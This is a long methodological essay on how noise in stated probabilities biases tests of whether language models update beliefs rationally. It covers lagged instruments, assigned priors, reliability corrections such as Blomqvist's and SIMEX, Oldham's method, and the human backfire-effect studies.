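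Suppose the price equals the model's latent prior plus the effect of these extra facts, which has a variance of 0.02. The evidence then reveals some of the facts and moves a rational model halfway towards the price on average. The covariance of updates and prices is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 and the covariance of priors and prices is 0.04, so the estimated slope is +0.25, and the tester would call a rational model strongly entrenched. If the noise in the priors had a standard deviation of only 0.05, the ordinary regression would have given −0.06. The martingale property covers only what the model already knows, so a valid instrument has to come from that knowledge.

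### The previous belief as an instrument

Some tests record a whole series of beliefs but ask only once at each step. Akke and colleagues had this kind of data, and used the belief from one step earlier as the instrument. For three consecutive stated beliefs:

update = next belief − current belief

lagged slope = Cov(update, previous belief) / Cov(current belief, previous belief)

The update contains the errors in the next and current beliefs, while the instrument contains only the error in the previous belief. If errors at different steps are unrelated, they drop out of both covariances in the slope. A rational agent already knew its previous belief when it formed the current one, so the previous belief can't predict its next update. The numerator is then zero, and so is the slope.

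The method fails when errors persist from one step to the next. This can happen if the model sees its earlier numbers, because an accidentally high answer may pull up the next one and, more weakly, the one after that. It can also happen if a judge model keeps misreading an argument in the same way. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the errors have a correlation of 0.5 one step apart and 0.25 two steps apart. If the latent beliefs at consecutive steps have a covariance of 0.04, a rational model's ordinary slope is −0.10 and its lagged slope is −0.06, so the instrument removes less than half of the bias.

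In the tests by Akke and colleagues, a judge model scored the reasoning from each step. The tested models' random leanings helped determine which experiments they ran, and the models could see the results of all their past experiments, so some errors may have persisted.

The lagged instrument can't be used for the first update, because there is no earlier belief to serve as the instrument. This is a serious gap, because the first update is the only one that starts from the model's own prior knowledge, and in these tests beliefs moved about three times as far at that step as at later ones. It is also the only update in an ordinary test with one prior and one posterior. Asking for the initial prior twice solves the problem.

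Akke and colleagues checked their method on a simulated agent that had to find a hidden combination of components. After each experiment, the agent saw a noisy count of how many components were right and updated exactly by Bayes' rule. The researchers added fresh random noise to the beliefs they recorded, choosing the amount so that the estimated noise matched that in the language models' judged beliefs. They ran 300 simulated campaigns and repeated the check in a setting where more beliefs lay near 0 or 1.

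| Measure | Predicted | Simulated | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, uncorrected | −0.0397 | −0.0352 | −0.0406 to −0.0301 |
| Slope, lagged instrument | 0 | +0.0021 | −0.0029 to +0.0068 |
| Slope, lagged instrument, beliefs near 0 or 1 | 0 | +0.0003 | −0.0011 to +0.0016 |
| Excess movement, uncorrected | +0.0250 | +0.0241 | +0.0211 to +0.0271 |
| Excess movement, corrected | 0 | −0.0013 | −0.0041 to +0.0015 |
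| Excess movement, corrected, beliefs near 0 or 1 | 0 | −0.0005 | −0.0029 to +0.0020 |

The uncorrected measures would have made a perfectly rational agent appear to overreact, with intervals far from zero. Both corrections brought the results back to zero, even near the ends of the scale, where the simple noise model is least accurate. The spurious slope is much closer to zero than the −0.20 in the worked example because the reliability implied by the predicted value is about 0.96.

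The simulation used a rational agent and errors that were independent from step to step, so it couldn't show how the lagged instrument affects the estimate for an agent that really overreacts. Like noise, an overreaction to the latest signal is present in the current belief but absent from the previous one, so the instrument tends to filter it out.

The exaggerating observer described earlier shows that this problem can give the lagged slope the wrong sign. Suppose the observer starts at 0.25 on half the questions and 0.75 on the rest, with both priors calibrated, and reports every belief without error. It then sees two signals that are each right 75% of the time, but treats both as right 90% of the time. For the second update, the ordinary slope is −0.16, which correctly indicates overcorrection, but the lagged slope is +0.14. On average, the first signal moves the observer's beliefs too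 far towards the middle, and the second moves them part of the way back to where they started. Because the instrument is correlated with this return, the lagged slope wrongly suggests entrenchment.

A lagged slope that differs from zero is still evidence against rational updating if the noise assumptions hold and the priors are calibrated. But its size, and even its sign, can differ from those of the true update-on-prior slope. A negative lagged slope is more persuasive than a positive one because the method tends to hide overreaction.

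### Assigning the prior

A tester can supply the prior instead of measuring it. The tester then knows the predictor exactly, so it has no elicitation noise to correct.

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* does this with records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. Qwen3-8B estimated, at scheduled points during the first day, the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. At every point after the first, the prompt also included an earlier assessment that contained only a supplied risk, set to one of five values from 10% to 90%.

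Across the 4,574 points with complete results, each extra 10 percentage points of supplied risk raised the new estimate by 3.05 percentage points (95% interval 3.01 to 3.10), and going from 10% to 90% raised it by 26.2. The estimate rose or stayed level at every increase in only 70% of individual cases. When the researchers repeated the experiment with patients at risk of needing drugs to support their blood pressure, each extra 10 percentage points raised the estimate by 2.89 percentage points, and going from 10% to 90% raised it by 24.5.

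Because nothing else in the prompt changed, the supplied number must have caused these shifts. It is harder to tell whether they were too large or too small. If an estimate rises by 0.305 for each unit of supplied prior, the slope of update on prior is 0.305 − 1, or about −0.70. With measured priors, where the benchmark is zero, this would indicate extreme overcorrection. But a prior that the tester assigns at random is unrelated to the truth, so it can't be calibrated, and zero is the wrong benchmark. If the evidence settles the question, a rational agent reaches the same answer from any assigned prior, so its slope is −1.

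The log-odds regression described earlier works better here, because Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1 on the prior whether or not the prior is accurate. Given priors of 10% and 90%, a Bayesian who accepted the supplied number would reach estimates only 26 points apart if the evidence favoured one outcome by about 25 to 1. The measurements in this study were much less informative than that to the model. Without an earlier assessment, its risk estimates ranked a patient who would need a ventilator above one who wouldn't only 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

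On that reading, the model gave the supplied prior far too little weight. The researchers conclude instead that unsupported earlier numbers had too much influence. Their reading is also reasonable, since the assessment came with no supporting findings and the model had current measurements to use. We can't tell from the experiment which reading is right without first establishing how the model should have interpreted the number.

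Li and colleagues compare one head in two tosses with twenty heads in forty. Both suggest a probability of 0.5, but for an observer who started with no preference between possible biases, one more head raises the first estimate to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. A bare "50%" doesn't indicate how much evidence is behind it, so the model has to guess how firmly to hold that belief.

In their experiments, models differed widely in how much weight they gave a probability of heads that the prompt attributed to a source. The researchers showed the models sixteen new tosses and asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred. Llama-3.1-8B kept the reported probability, while five other models gave it as much weight as 11 to 288 tosses. The researchers also asked for the probability that the next toss would be heads, which should lead to the same answer. On this question, Llama-3.1-8B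 revised the reported probability, and the other models gave it between a third and a twenty-ninth of the earlier weight. When the prompt instead told models to assume a probability, none revised it on the first question, but four did on the second.

Statisticians call the gap between an assigned value and the one that actually takes effect Berkson error. *Regressions with Berkson errors in covariates* (2013) discusses experiments in which researchers impose a condition, such as an oven setting, but the true condition differs from it. If a model's actual prior scatters randomly around the assigned number, the error adds scatter to a straight-line regression without biasing the slope. If the model moves only part of the way to the assigned number, the slope is biased. Suppose the model adopts a belief of 0.7 when told 0.9, and 0.3 when told 0.1. With worthless evidence, a tester who treats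 the assigned numbers as the model's actual priors will find a slope of −0.50 when regressing the change in belief on the assigned prior.

A sensible precaution is to supply the number and ask for the model's probability before showing any evidence. In this example, the answers would show that the model had moved only halfway. The check can fail, because a model may repeat a number without using it. Llama-3.1-8B's explicit estimates followed the reported probability, but the probability it gave to heads hardly changed when Li and colleagues had it continue the sequence of tosses.

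It may be better to give the model reasons for the prior, such as counts of past cases, and let it reason before answering. When three of the larger models in the coin experiments reasoned first, they gave 64 earlier tosses as much weight as 58 to 67 new ones, whether the prompt listed the earlier tosses or only summarised them.

Changing a model's internal activations is not a reliable way to set its beliefs. Li and colleagues used this method to give models the belief they would have formed after seeing a record of coin tosses with a higher or lower share of heads. In two small models, the installed belief kept less than a quarter of its influence after sixteen new tosses, while a belief based on a real record kept over 40%.

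### Choosing a design

For a new test with one prior and one posterior, it is usually best to ask for the prior twice, which takes three calls per question instead of two. If the second request for the prior includes a neutral passage about as long as the evidence, the answer can serve as a control, a second draw and an instrument. The split-draw slope shows the direction of any bias, and the method of Gillen and colleagues estimates its size. If the noise is the same as in the worked example and the evidence shifts latent beliefs with a standard deviation of 0.10, about 600 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a true slope of 0.10.

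A second draw matters most for less capable models, but it is worth taking for strong ones too. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's latent belief from many different responses, then checks how well a single stated probability can stand in for it. For the best models, the single number retained over 90% of the latent belief's power to predict the model's other responses. For weak models, it retained much less. Even a reliability of 0.9 would leave a rational model with a slope of −0.10, though the 90% figure measures predictive power, which is not the same as reliability.

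When the first answer has to stay in the conversation, as in a study of long dialogues, the second draw should come from a separate copy of the conversation up to that point. The control arm then needs to include the first answer too, because the evidence arm does. With that answer visible, the control slope no longer measures reliability but how far the model drifts from its own answer without new information.

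The lagged instrument is mainly for existing data that can't be collected again. The method itself needs no new measurements, but the tester should rerun a sample of the steps to check whether the errors persist, and should treat the first update separately.

None of these methods corrects for a miscalibrated prior. Control arms and instruments recover the slope a tester would have found with noise-free beliefs, but overconfident priors also make that slope negative. Before attributing a negative slope to how the model responds to evidence, a tester working with forecasting questions can check the priors' calibration by averaging several draws for each question and comparing the averages with the outcomes.

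Assigned priors suit a different question, which is what a model does with a probability it is given. When a hospital system puts yesterday's risk estimate into today's prompt, for example, the effect of that number matters even if the model never adopts it as a belief.

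## Correcting and weighting with a reliability estimate

A tester who has already collected one prior and one posterior per question can still remove the noise artefact by estimating the reliability, R. If the same version of the model is available, the tester can estimate R by measuring the prior again on a sample of the questions, and then use R to calculate the correction.

### Blomqvist's correction

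The observed slope is R × b − (1 − R), where b is the true slope. Solving for b gives:

b = (observed slope + 1 − R) / R

The statistician Nils Blomqvist published this correction in 1977 for medical studies of how a change depends on its starting value. In the running example, the observed slope is −0.12 and R is 0.8, so b is (−0.12 + 0.20) / 0.8 = +0.10, the correct value.

The corrected slope b depends heavily on R. The same observed slope would imply a b of about −0.02 if R were 0.9 and about +0.26 if R were 0.7. b is zero when R equals 1 plus the observed slope, which is 0.88 here, so a tester who only wants to know the direction of the bias only needs to know whether R is above or below 0.88.

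Chiolero and colleagues tested the correction on simulated body-mass measurements of 500 children, in which heavier children truly gained more. The corrected association was right on average, even when error made up half the measurement variance. When they underestimated the error variance, the corrected association was too low because part of the artefact remained.

The correction also assumes that the errors in the prior and posterior are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, a rational model's observed slope is only −0.10, and the correction turns it into +0.125, so the tester would report entrenchment that doesn't exist. Shaw and Shepherd (2026), in *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates*, describe a similar problem in medical records, where one wrong diagnosis date can corrupt both a patient's starting measurements and the recorded time until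 a later event. They note that most research on measurement error deals with errors in the predictor or the outcome, but not both.

Their remedies rely on a subset of records for which researchers know the true values. Nobody can look up a latent belief, but a tester can get close by asking for both the prior and the posterior about twenty times on a random subset of questions. Subtracting these averages from the original answers gives an estimate of each error, and the tester can then calculate the correlation r between the errors in the prior and the posterior. If the two errors have equal variances, the correction becomes:

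b = [observed slope + (1 − r)(1 − R)] / R

### How certain the corrected slope is

R is an estimate, and ignoring its uncertainty makes the interval for b too narrow. Suppose the running example has 600 questions, and the evidence shifts latent beliefs with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the tester treats R = 0.8 as exact, the 95% interval for b runs from +0.02 to +0.18, which seems to establish entrenchment. But if R comes from a separate sample of 100 questions asked three times each, it has a standard error of about 0.03. With this error included, the interval runs from −0.01 to +0.21, which includes zero.

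The easiest way to allow for both sources of uncertainty is to resample whole questions:

1. Draw questions at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data. Keep each question's prior, posterior and repeated answers together.
2. Calculate the observed slope, R and the corrected slope from this new set.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the corrected slopes.

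If only some questions have repeated answers, the tester should resample those questions separately from the others, so that the number of each kind is the same in every new set. The tester should resample whole questions rather than individual answers, because answers to the same question share a latent belief.

Sometimes the tester can't repeat any questions and has to take R from another study. Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, recommend correcting the result with many values of the noise variance from a plausible range. In their example, a rise of 10 points in pregnant women's blood pressure was associated with a rise of 1.18 units in a marker of poor kidney function. Correction raised this to between 1.75 and 2.38, depending on the assumed noise, so the association stayed positive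 throughout the range. In the running example, if the tester knew only that R was between 0.7 and 0.9, the sign of the corrected slope would be uncertain, because it is positive for some values of R in that range and negative for others.

Fontanari and Santos prefer to leave the slope uncorrected and check whether its interval includes R − 1, the value expected from noise alone. In their simulations with 100 patients, the corrected slope had about twice the variance of the uncorrected one. With fewer than 50 patients, it became unstable because the estimated latent variance in the denominator sometimes came close to zero. This is a good reason to distrust a corrected slope from a small test. But if the tester treats R as known, the correction only subtracts R − 1 and divides by R, so both methods lead to the same conclusion about whether b could be zero, and the correction also estimates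 how large b is.

In one of their examples, which used 30 lizards, those that already tolerated heat well gained less tolerance after exposure to high temperatures, with a slope of −0.87 (95% interval −1.26 to −0.42). Noise alone could explain this if the reliability was 0.585 or lower, but not if it was 0.69, the figure for human blood pressure. The original data didn't include the reliability, so we can't tell from them whether these lizards face a real biological limit.

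Even without an estimate of R, the data limit the possible values of b. If the noise is equally large in the prior and the posterior, its variance can't exceed the variance in the posteriors that the priors leave unexplained. In the running example, this limits b to between −0.12 and +0.23. More questions would not narrow this range much. Fontanari and Santos found a range of nearly the same width for the 30 lizards as for a data set of 111 birds.

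### Regression calibration

Regression calibration corrects the individual priors instead of the slope. The tester replaces each stated prior with the latent belief expected behind it:

calibrated prior = average prior + R × (stated prior − average prior)

This is the adjustment that turned a stated 0.9 into 0.82 in the running example.

This method gives the wrong answer in a belief test if the tester regresses the recorded updates on the calibrated priors. The slope goes from −0.12 to −0.12 / 0.8 = −0.15, which is further from the true slope of +0.10. As *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error* explains, the standard method assumes that the error in the predictor is unrelated to the outcome. A recorded update breaks this assumption because it contains the prior's error.

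The solution is to use the posterior as the outcome. Its slope on the stated priors is 0.88, and its slope on the calibrated priors is 0.88 / 0.8 = 1.10. Subtracting 1 gives +0.10, the same value as Blomqvist's correction.

With only one predictor, regression calibration therefore adds nothing to the slope estimate. It is more useful with several predictors, as in the log-odds regression of the posterior on the prior and the evidence. In the earlier example, latent priors and evidence strengths had a correlation of 0.5, and noise gave a rational model estimated weights of 0.75 on the prior and 1.125 on the evidence. The best estimate of the latent prior also depends on the evidence, because claims with strong supporting evidence tend to have higher latent priors. If both variables average zero, the calibrated prior is 0.75 × the stated prior + 0.125 × the evidence strength. Using it in the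 regression in place of the stated prior brings both weights back to 1.

A tester may apply regression calibration to answers averaged over several wordings of each question, some of which the model refused to answer. *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error* warns that a single noise estimate is then wrong if some measurements are noisier than others. The tester should estimate the noise separately for each wording and, for each question, combine the estimates for the wordings the model answered.

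### Simulation-extrapolation

Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, estimates the effect of noise by adding more of it. The tester adds random errors to the stated priors, recalculates the updates and fits the slope again. The tester repeats this about 100 times for each of several amounts of added noise, plots the average slopes and extends the curve back to zero total noise.

In the running example, the noise variance is 0.01. The variance of the added noise is a multiple of this, so a multiple of 1 doubles the total noise variance, and a multiple of −1 would reduce it to zero.

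| Multiple of the noise variance added | Average slope |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 |
| 1 | −0.27 |
| 1.5 | −0.32 |
| 2 | −0.37 |

The result depends on which curve is fitted to these points and extended to −1. A straight line gives a slope of −0.01, and a quadratic gives +0.07. Only a curve of the form A + B / (C + multiple) gives the true +0.10, because the slope follows that formula. The tester also has to recalculate the updates from the noisier priors. Adding noise to the predictor but keeping the original updates gives −0.15, the same wrong answer as careless regression calibration.

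*STRATOS guidance document on measurement error* (2020), written for medical statisticians, presents regression calibration and SIMEX as two of the simpler methods. Nab and Groenwold compared them in simulations and found a median bias of 0.8% for regression calibration and −19% for SIMEX. SIMEX was biased whenever reliability was below 0.8, and its 95% intervals had a median coverage of only 85%. In the kidney example, where reliability was about 0.6, SIMEX raised the estimated effect from 1.18 to 1.67, while regression calibration raised it to 2.04.

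A tester has little reason to use SIMEX for an ordinary update-on-prior slope. But SIMEX needs no formula for the bias, so a tester could use it for other analyses, such as a comparison between groups of questions, by adding noise to the priors and sorting the questions again each time. It can also handle noise that differs between cases. *Measurement errors in control risk regression*, which concerns regressions across medical studies, describes a version that uses separate error variances and covariances for each study. In a belief test, the tester would treat each question as a study and could add correlated errors to each question's prior and posterior.

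### Weighting questions by reliability

A model may answer some questions consistently and others erratically. It seems sensible to give the erratic ones less influence on the slope, and a tester with repeated answers can calculate a weight for each question:

weight = latent variance / (latent variance + this question's noise variance)

The latent variance is the same for every question. Each question's noise variance is the variance of its repeated answers, divided by the number of answers if the tester uses their average as the prior. In the earlier table of invented answers, the latent variance was 0.0407. If the tester uses a single answer as the prior, question D, whose answers varied most, has a noise variance of 0.0225 and a weight of 0.64, while question E, whose answers varied least, has a weight of 0.94. The tester then chooses the line that minimises the weighted sum of squared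 errors.

A variance calculated from three answers is very rough. If the noise follows a bell curve, the estimate can easily be a tenth of the true variance or three times as large. A sensible compromise is to average each question's own variance with the variance for the whole question set. Some testers may prefer to weight by 1 / noise variance, which reduces the weight of noisy questions much more sharply. But a model that rounds its answers may give the same number three times, in which case the estimated variance would be zero and the weight infinite.

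Giving noisy questions less weight reduces the artefact because noise then makes up a smaller share of the weighted variance of the priors. It can't remove the artefact completely, because every question with any weight still has some error in its prior.

In the earlier case of uneven noise, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 on half the questions and 0.14 on the other half, and overall reliability was 0.8. We can compare two models in this case, assuming latent beliefs have the same average and spread in both halves. The first model is rational on every question. The second is rational on the low-noise questions but entrenched on the high-noise ones, where its true slope is +0.20, so its true slope over all questions is +0.10.

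| Weighting | Influence of noisy questions | Rational model, observed | Mixed model, observed | Mixed model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | −0.20 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| By reliability | 40% | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.08 |
| By 1 / noise variance | 2% | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Noisy questions dropped | 0% | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Weighting by reliability removes little of the rational model's spurious slope, while the harsher methods remove nearly all of it. But for the mixed model, the harsher methods also remove the real entrenchment. The corrected slope of zero is accurate for the questions that still carry weight, but it gives almost no information about the questions on which the model is biased.

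Real question sets could easily have this problem, because noisy questions aren't a random selection and may be the ambiguous or difficult ones. Weighting also tends to favour questions on which the model is already nearly certain, because noise is smaller near 0 and 1. A tester studying how a model revises uncertain beliefs would then be giving little weight to the most relevant questions.

If the tester weights the questions, the correction has to use a reliability calculated with the same weights. Correcting the mixed model's slope of −0.02 (second to last in the table) with the unweighted reliability of 0.8 would give about +0.23.

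Correcting the quiet and noisy questions separately is usually better. In this example, the noisy questions have a reliability of 0.67 and an observed slope of −0.19, which gives a corrected slope of +0.20. The corrected slope for the quiet questions is zero. The tester can report both slopes and their average, +0.10. The tester can also average ten priors for each noisy question and use one for each quiet question. This reduces the rational model's spurious slope from −0.20 to −0.03 without changing which questions the result applies to.

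### Oldham's method

In 1962 the statistician P. D. Oldham proposed comparing the change between two measurements with their average instead of with the first measurement. This method is attractive for existing data because it needs no estimate of R. An error in the prior pushes the update and the average in opposite directions, but an error in the posterior pushes both the same way. When the two errors have equal variances, these effects cancel, and noise no longer creates a negative slope.

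*An unbiased method of assessing the influence of baseline on change*, from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, illustrates its method with ten pairs of unrelated random numbers. The difference between the two numbers (first minus second) had a correlation of 0.60 with the first number but only 0.16 with their sum.

The covariance behind the method reveals what it actually tests:

covariance of update and average = (variance of posteriors − variance of priors) / 2

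This is zero exactly when the posteriors have the same variance as the priors. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, a paper on stroke recovery, makes the same point and favors reporting the ratio of the two variances directly.

Equal spread is the wrong null hypothesis for a belief test, because a rational agent's beliefs spread out as evidence arrives. If updates are unrelated to priors, as the martingale property requires, then:

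variance of posteriors = variance of priors + variance of updates

The rational observer from the opening section starts at 0.25 on half the questions and 0.75 on the rest. The variance of its beliefs is 0.0625 before the signal and 0.10 after it. The ordinary slope is zero, but the Oldham slope is +0.26, so a tester who expected zero would call this observer entrenched.

A model can also update badly and still pass Oldham's test. In the running example, if the evidence adds unpredictable shifts with a standard deviation of 0.10, the Oldham slope is zero when the true slope is about −0.13, because overcorrection narrows the spread of beliefs by as much as the evidence widens it. A model that ignored its prior and gave an unrelated answer after the evidence would have a true slope of −1, but it would also pass if its answers stayed as spread out as before.

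When Jenkins and Cardei applied Oldham's method across seven language models, a correlation of −0.55 between starting values and total change became −0.02. This shows that the models' final values were about as spread out as their starting values, but not whether each model updated rationally.

### The debate in medical statistics

Chiolero and colleagues say that earlier reviews of these methods sometimes conflicted sharply. One objection to Blomqvist's correction is that it deals only with measurement error, while differences in how patients respond to treatment can also cause regression to the mean. In their simulations, Chiolero and colleagues found the correction accurate whether these differences were small or large. They criticise Oldham's method because it estimates how change relates to the level halfway through the study, when researchers usually want to know how change relates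 to the starting level.

The martingale property concerns the expected update given the prior, so the relevant slope in a belief test is the one on the prior, which Blomqvist's correction estimates. Differences in how patients respond correspond to differences in what the evidence reveals about each question. As explained earlier, these differences don't bias the slope.

Fontanari and Santos most strongly criticize a method that Berry and colleagues published in 1984 and that later became popular in ecology. It uses the correlation between the two measurements to remove regression to the mean, so it doesn't need R either. In effect, it adds 1 minus that correlation to the observed slope. But noise and variation in the true changes can both lower the correlation, and the method treats both as noise. In the running example, it would give a rational model a slope of about +0.07.

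The choice of correction method can change a study's conclusion. Researchers studied 111 blue tits to see whether long telomeres, the protective caps on chromosomes, shorten faster than short ones. The uncorrected slope of shortening on initial length was 0.77. The method of Berry and colleagues reduced it to −0.01, which suggests no relationship, while Blomqvist's correction gave 0.52. Fontanari and Santos used a reliability of 0.479 from other studies, and their interval for the corrected slope ran from −0.32 to 1.08, which is too wide to show whether long telomeres shorten faster.

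A related dispute, called Lord's paradox after the psychologist Frederic Lord, concerns comparisons between groups. Researchers can compare the groups' average changes, or compare their final values after adjusting for starting values, and the two methods can disagree. Suppose one model's latent beliefs average 0.6 and another's average 0.4, each measured with a reliability of 0.8, and neither model's beliefs change. The average update is zero for both models. But among questions with the same stated prior, the first model's posteriors will be 0.04 higher on average, because each model's answers regress towards its own average. A tester could mistake this for a difference in how the models responded to the evidence.

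Even a correctly estimated slope may have more than one possible explanation. Chiolero and colleagues mention the "horse-racing effect", in which the horses in front halfway through a race tend to pull further ahead because they are faster. Similarly, a model that responds to evidence too slowly may have high beliefs on questions where the evidence has been favourable, and these beliefs may keep rising as it catches up. Its slope would then be positive even if it had no tendency to favour what it already believed.

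## Corrections that seemed to backfire in human studies

Measurement reliability became central to a long dispute in psychology about the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the false belief it was meant to remove. Researchers say a correction has backfired when belief in the false claim is higher afterwards than before, or higher than in a comparison group that saw no correction. The idea worried fact-checkers because it implied that debunking a myth could spread it.

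Psychologists have proposed two explanations for why corrections might backfire. In a worldview backfire, a correction threatens someone's politics or identity, and the person thinks up so many counterarguments that they end up more convinced of the myth. In a familiarity backfire, the correction repeats the myth, and people later remember the myth but forget that it was false.

### The early evidence

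In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave 130 American students a mock news article about a speech by President George W. Bush on the Iraq war. For a randomly chosen group, the article added that an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The students then rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that Iraq had had such weapons just before the invasion. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% agreed without the correction and 64% agreed with it. Among the other 97 students, the figures were 22% and 13%, respectively.

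Regression to the mean between two answers can't explain this result, because each student answered only once. Nyhan and Reifler chose this design because they expected students who had already given an answer to stick to it. Noise in a single answer doesn't bias a comparison between randomly assigned groups, but it makes the measured difference less precise when the groups are small. With so few conservatives, the 95% interval for the 32-percentage-point difference runs from about zero to about 65.

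Sainani and Nuzzo, two statisticians who host the podcast *Normal Curves*, reanalysed the original data. They found that most of the effect came from students who called themselves simply "conservative", whose average rating was 2.8 without the correction and 4.2 with it. Each group had only five of these students. All four "very conservative" students were in the group without a correction, so the regression's estimate of how such students respond to a correction was not based on any who had received one.

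When Nyhan and Reifler ran a modified version with 197 students a few months later, in spring 2006, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe Iraq had the weapons. They suggested this might be because the issue had become less important to conservatives. The correction still backfired among conservatives who named Iraq as the most important issue, but there were only eight of them. In the same study, a correction of the claim that tax cuts increase government revenue also backfired among conservatives, but one about stem-cell research did not.

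The evidence for familiarity backfires was weaker still. Its most cited source is an unpublished 2007 manuscript about a flyer that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. One of the manuscript's authors later wrote in a co-authored review that people who read the flyer were less willing to be vaccinated than people who read nothing. Sainani and Nuzzo found a draft in an internet archive. In that draft, the flyer's readers rated their likelihood of getting the vaccine at 3.2 out of 9, compared with 3.1 in the control group. A later version may have had different results, but Sainani and Nuzzo think such a large change between drafts is unlikely.

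### Failed replications and single questions

*Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) reviews the many attempts to replicate the effect. In the largest, published in 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter corrected claims on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,000 people. They chose politically charged issues, where a worldview backfire should be most likely, and found none. Another researcher repeated a vaccine experiment by Nyhan and Reifler with identical methods and also found no backfire. *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) agrees that later research and media coverage exaggerated the original finding, and that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

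The 2020 review also found that 81% of the reported backfires occurred where belief was measured with a single question, although only about half of the 72 measures in the review were single questions. Backfires appeared on 13 of the 35 single-question measures (37%) and 3 of the 37 others (8%). Combining several questions averages out some of the noise, much as asking a language model repeatedly does, so the pattern suggests that noise produced many of the backfires. But studies that use several questions may differ in other ways too, and few of the studies reported how reliable their measures were.

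### Why an unreliable question produces more increases

Suppose people rate a false claim from 0 to 10, read a correction, and rate it again three weeks later. The correction lowers everyone's latent belief by exactly 2 points. A researcher counts a backfire whenever someone's rating rises by at least 2 points, so noise must raise the second rating relative to the first by at least 4 points. The table shows how often this backfire appears if latent beliefs have a standard deviation of 2.5. It assumes normal distributions and ignores rounding and the ends of the scale.

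| Noise SD of each rating | Reliability | Apparent rises without a correction | Apparent rises after a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 8% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 24% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 32% | 17% |

On the noisiest question, a sixth of the people seem to have moved away from the correction, even though it worked on all of them. Noise in the second rating affects this fraction as much as noise in the first, which is not true of the update-on-prior slope.

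Regression to the mean also affects which people a correction seems to backfire on. Suppose the average first rating is 5 and the correction lowers latent belief by 2 points. On the noisiest question, people who first answered 1 have an average latent belief of about 3.4. The correction lowers this to 1.4, so their ratings rise by 0.4 on average. People who first answered 9 have an average latent belief of 6.6, and their ratings fall by 4.4, more than twice the true effect. Noise therefore makes a correction seem to backfire among people who doubted the claim and to work best on those who believed it most. Under the worldview explanation, strong believers should instead become more entrenched.

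The 2020 review describes a real case of this kind, a 2015 experiment that measured 315 adults' attitudes to vaccines before and after some of them saw information supporting vaccination. The people who began with the least favourable attitudes shifted most in favour of vaccines, while those who began with the most favourable attitudes became less favourable. The researchers attributed the second result to regression to the mean. Their five-question scale had a reliability of 0.84, so even a fairly reliable measure can show the effect in a group chosen for its extreme scores.

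### Testing 21 false claims against a control group

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, ran two nearly identical experiments, which 388 and 532 people completed. Participants rated their belief in 21 false claims, mixed with 21 true ones, from 0 to 10. One false claim was that Marmite, the British yeast spread, is mainly made from meat. Half of the participants read a short correction after each false claim, with an explanation and a reputable source, while the control group read no corrections. Everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups only in the second experiment.

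The corrections reduced belief overall, while belief in the control group rose slightly. The corrections did not backfire significantly for any claim. Average belief in the Marmite claim rose slightly after correction in the second experiment, and average belief that testosterone treatment helps older men keep their memory rose slightly in both experiments, but these rises could easily be due to chance.

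Average ratings can hide individual changes in opposite directions, so the researchers also counted the people whose ratings rose by at least 2 points. In the first experiment, this happened on average for 12.65% of the corrected group and 24.03% of the control group. In the second, the figures were apparently 14.05% and 24.82%. The article attaches these two figures to the opposite groups, but the same sentence describes the control group's rate as significantly higher, and the sign of the test statistic is consistent with that. The corrected group's rate was not significantly higher than the control group's on any claim.

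Without the control group, a researcher would have seen about one rating in eight rise after a correction and might have concluded that backfires were common.

The control group wasn't perfectly neutral, because people tend to believe a claim more after seeing it twice, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. This could have raised the control group's second ratings and hidden a backfire. Swire-Thompson and colleagues therefore also compared the corrected group's final ratings with the control group's first ratings, which repetition couldn't have affected. The corrected group's rating was significantly higher only for the Marmite claim in the second experiment (p = 0.022), and this difference wasn't significant after adjusting for testing 21 claims.

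### What predicted the increases

The share of corrected people whose ratings rose varied between claims, from about 3% to 34% in the second experiment. To find out why, the researchers correlated this share with several properties of each claim, and the table gives the results. They estimated the reliability of each claim's ratings from the correlation between the control group's first and second ratings.

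| Property of the claim | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | −0.61 | −0.73 |
| Importance to society | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Importance to the participant | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Belief before the correction | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Familiarity | −0.40 | −0.82 |
| Rise in the control group's belief | +0.58 | +0.59 |

Belief increased more often for claims that were measured less reliably, as the calculation above predicts. The reliability estimates and the increases came from different people, so random errors in the same answers can't have caused the correlation. But the two experiments aren't fully independent tests, because the researchers pooled both control groups to estimate reliability.

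The results gave little support to the worldview explanation, because neither kind of importance was significantly related to the increases. In the second experiment, ratings rose more often on claims that people had initially believed less, as expected from regression to the mean.

Familiarity is harder to dismiss, because in the second experiment less familiar claims had more increases, and this correlation was stronger than the one with reliability. But familiar claims also tended to be more reliable, with a correlation of 0.76, and 21 claims are too few to separate the two. When Swire-Thompson and colleagues entered reliability into a regression first, it explained 71% of the variation between claims, and familiarity added less than 7%. The first property's share includes everything the two explain jointly, so these percentages don't show that reliability matters ten times as much. In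 the first experiment, familiarity added nothing significant.

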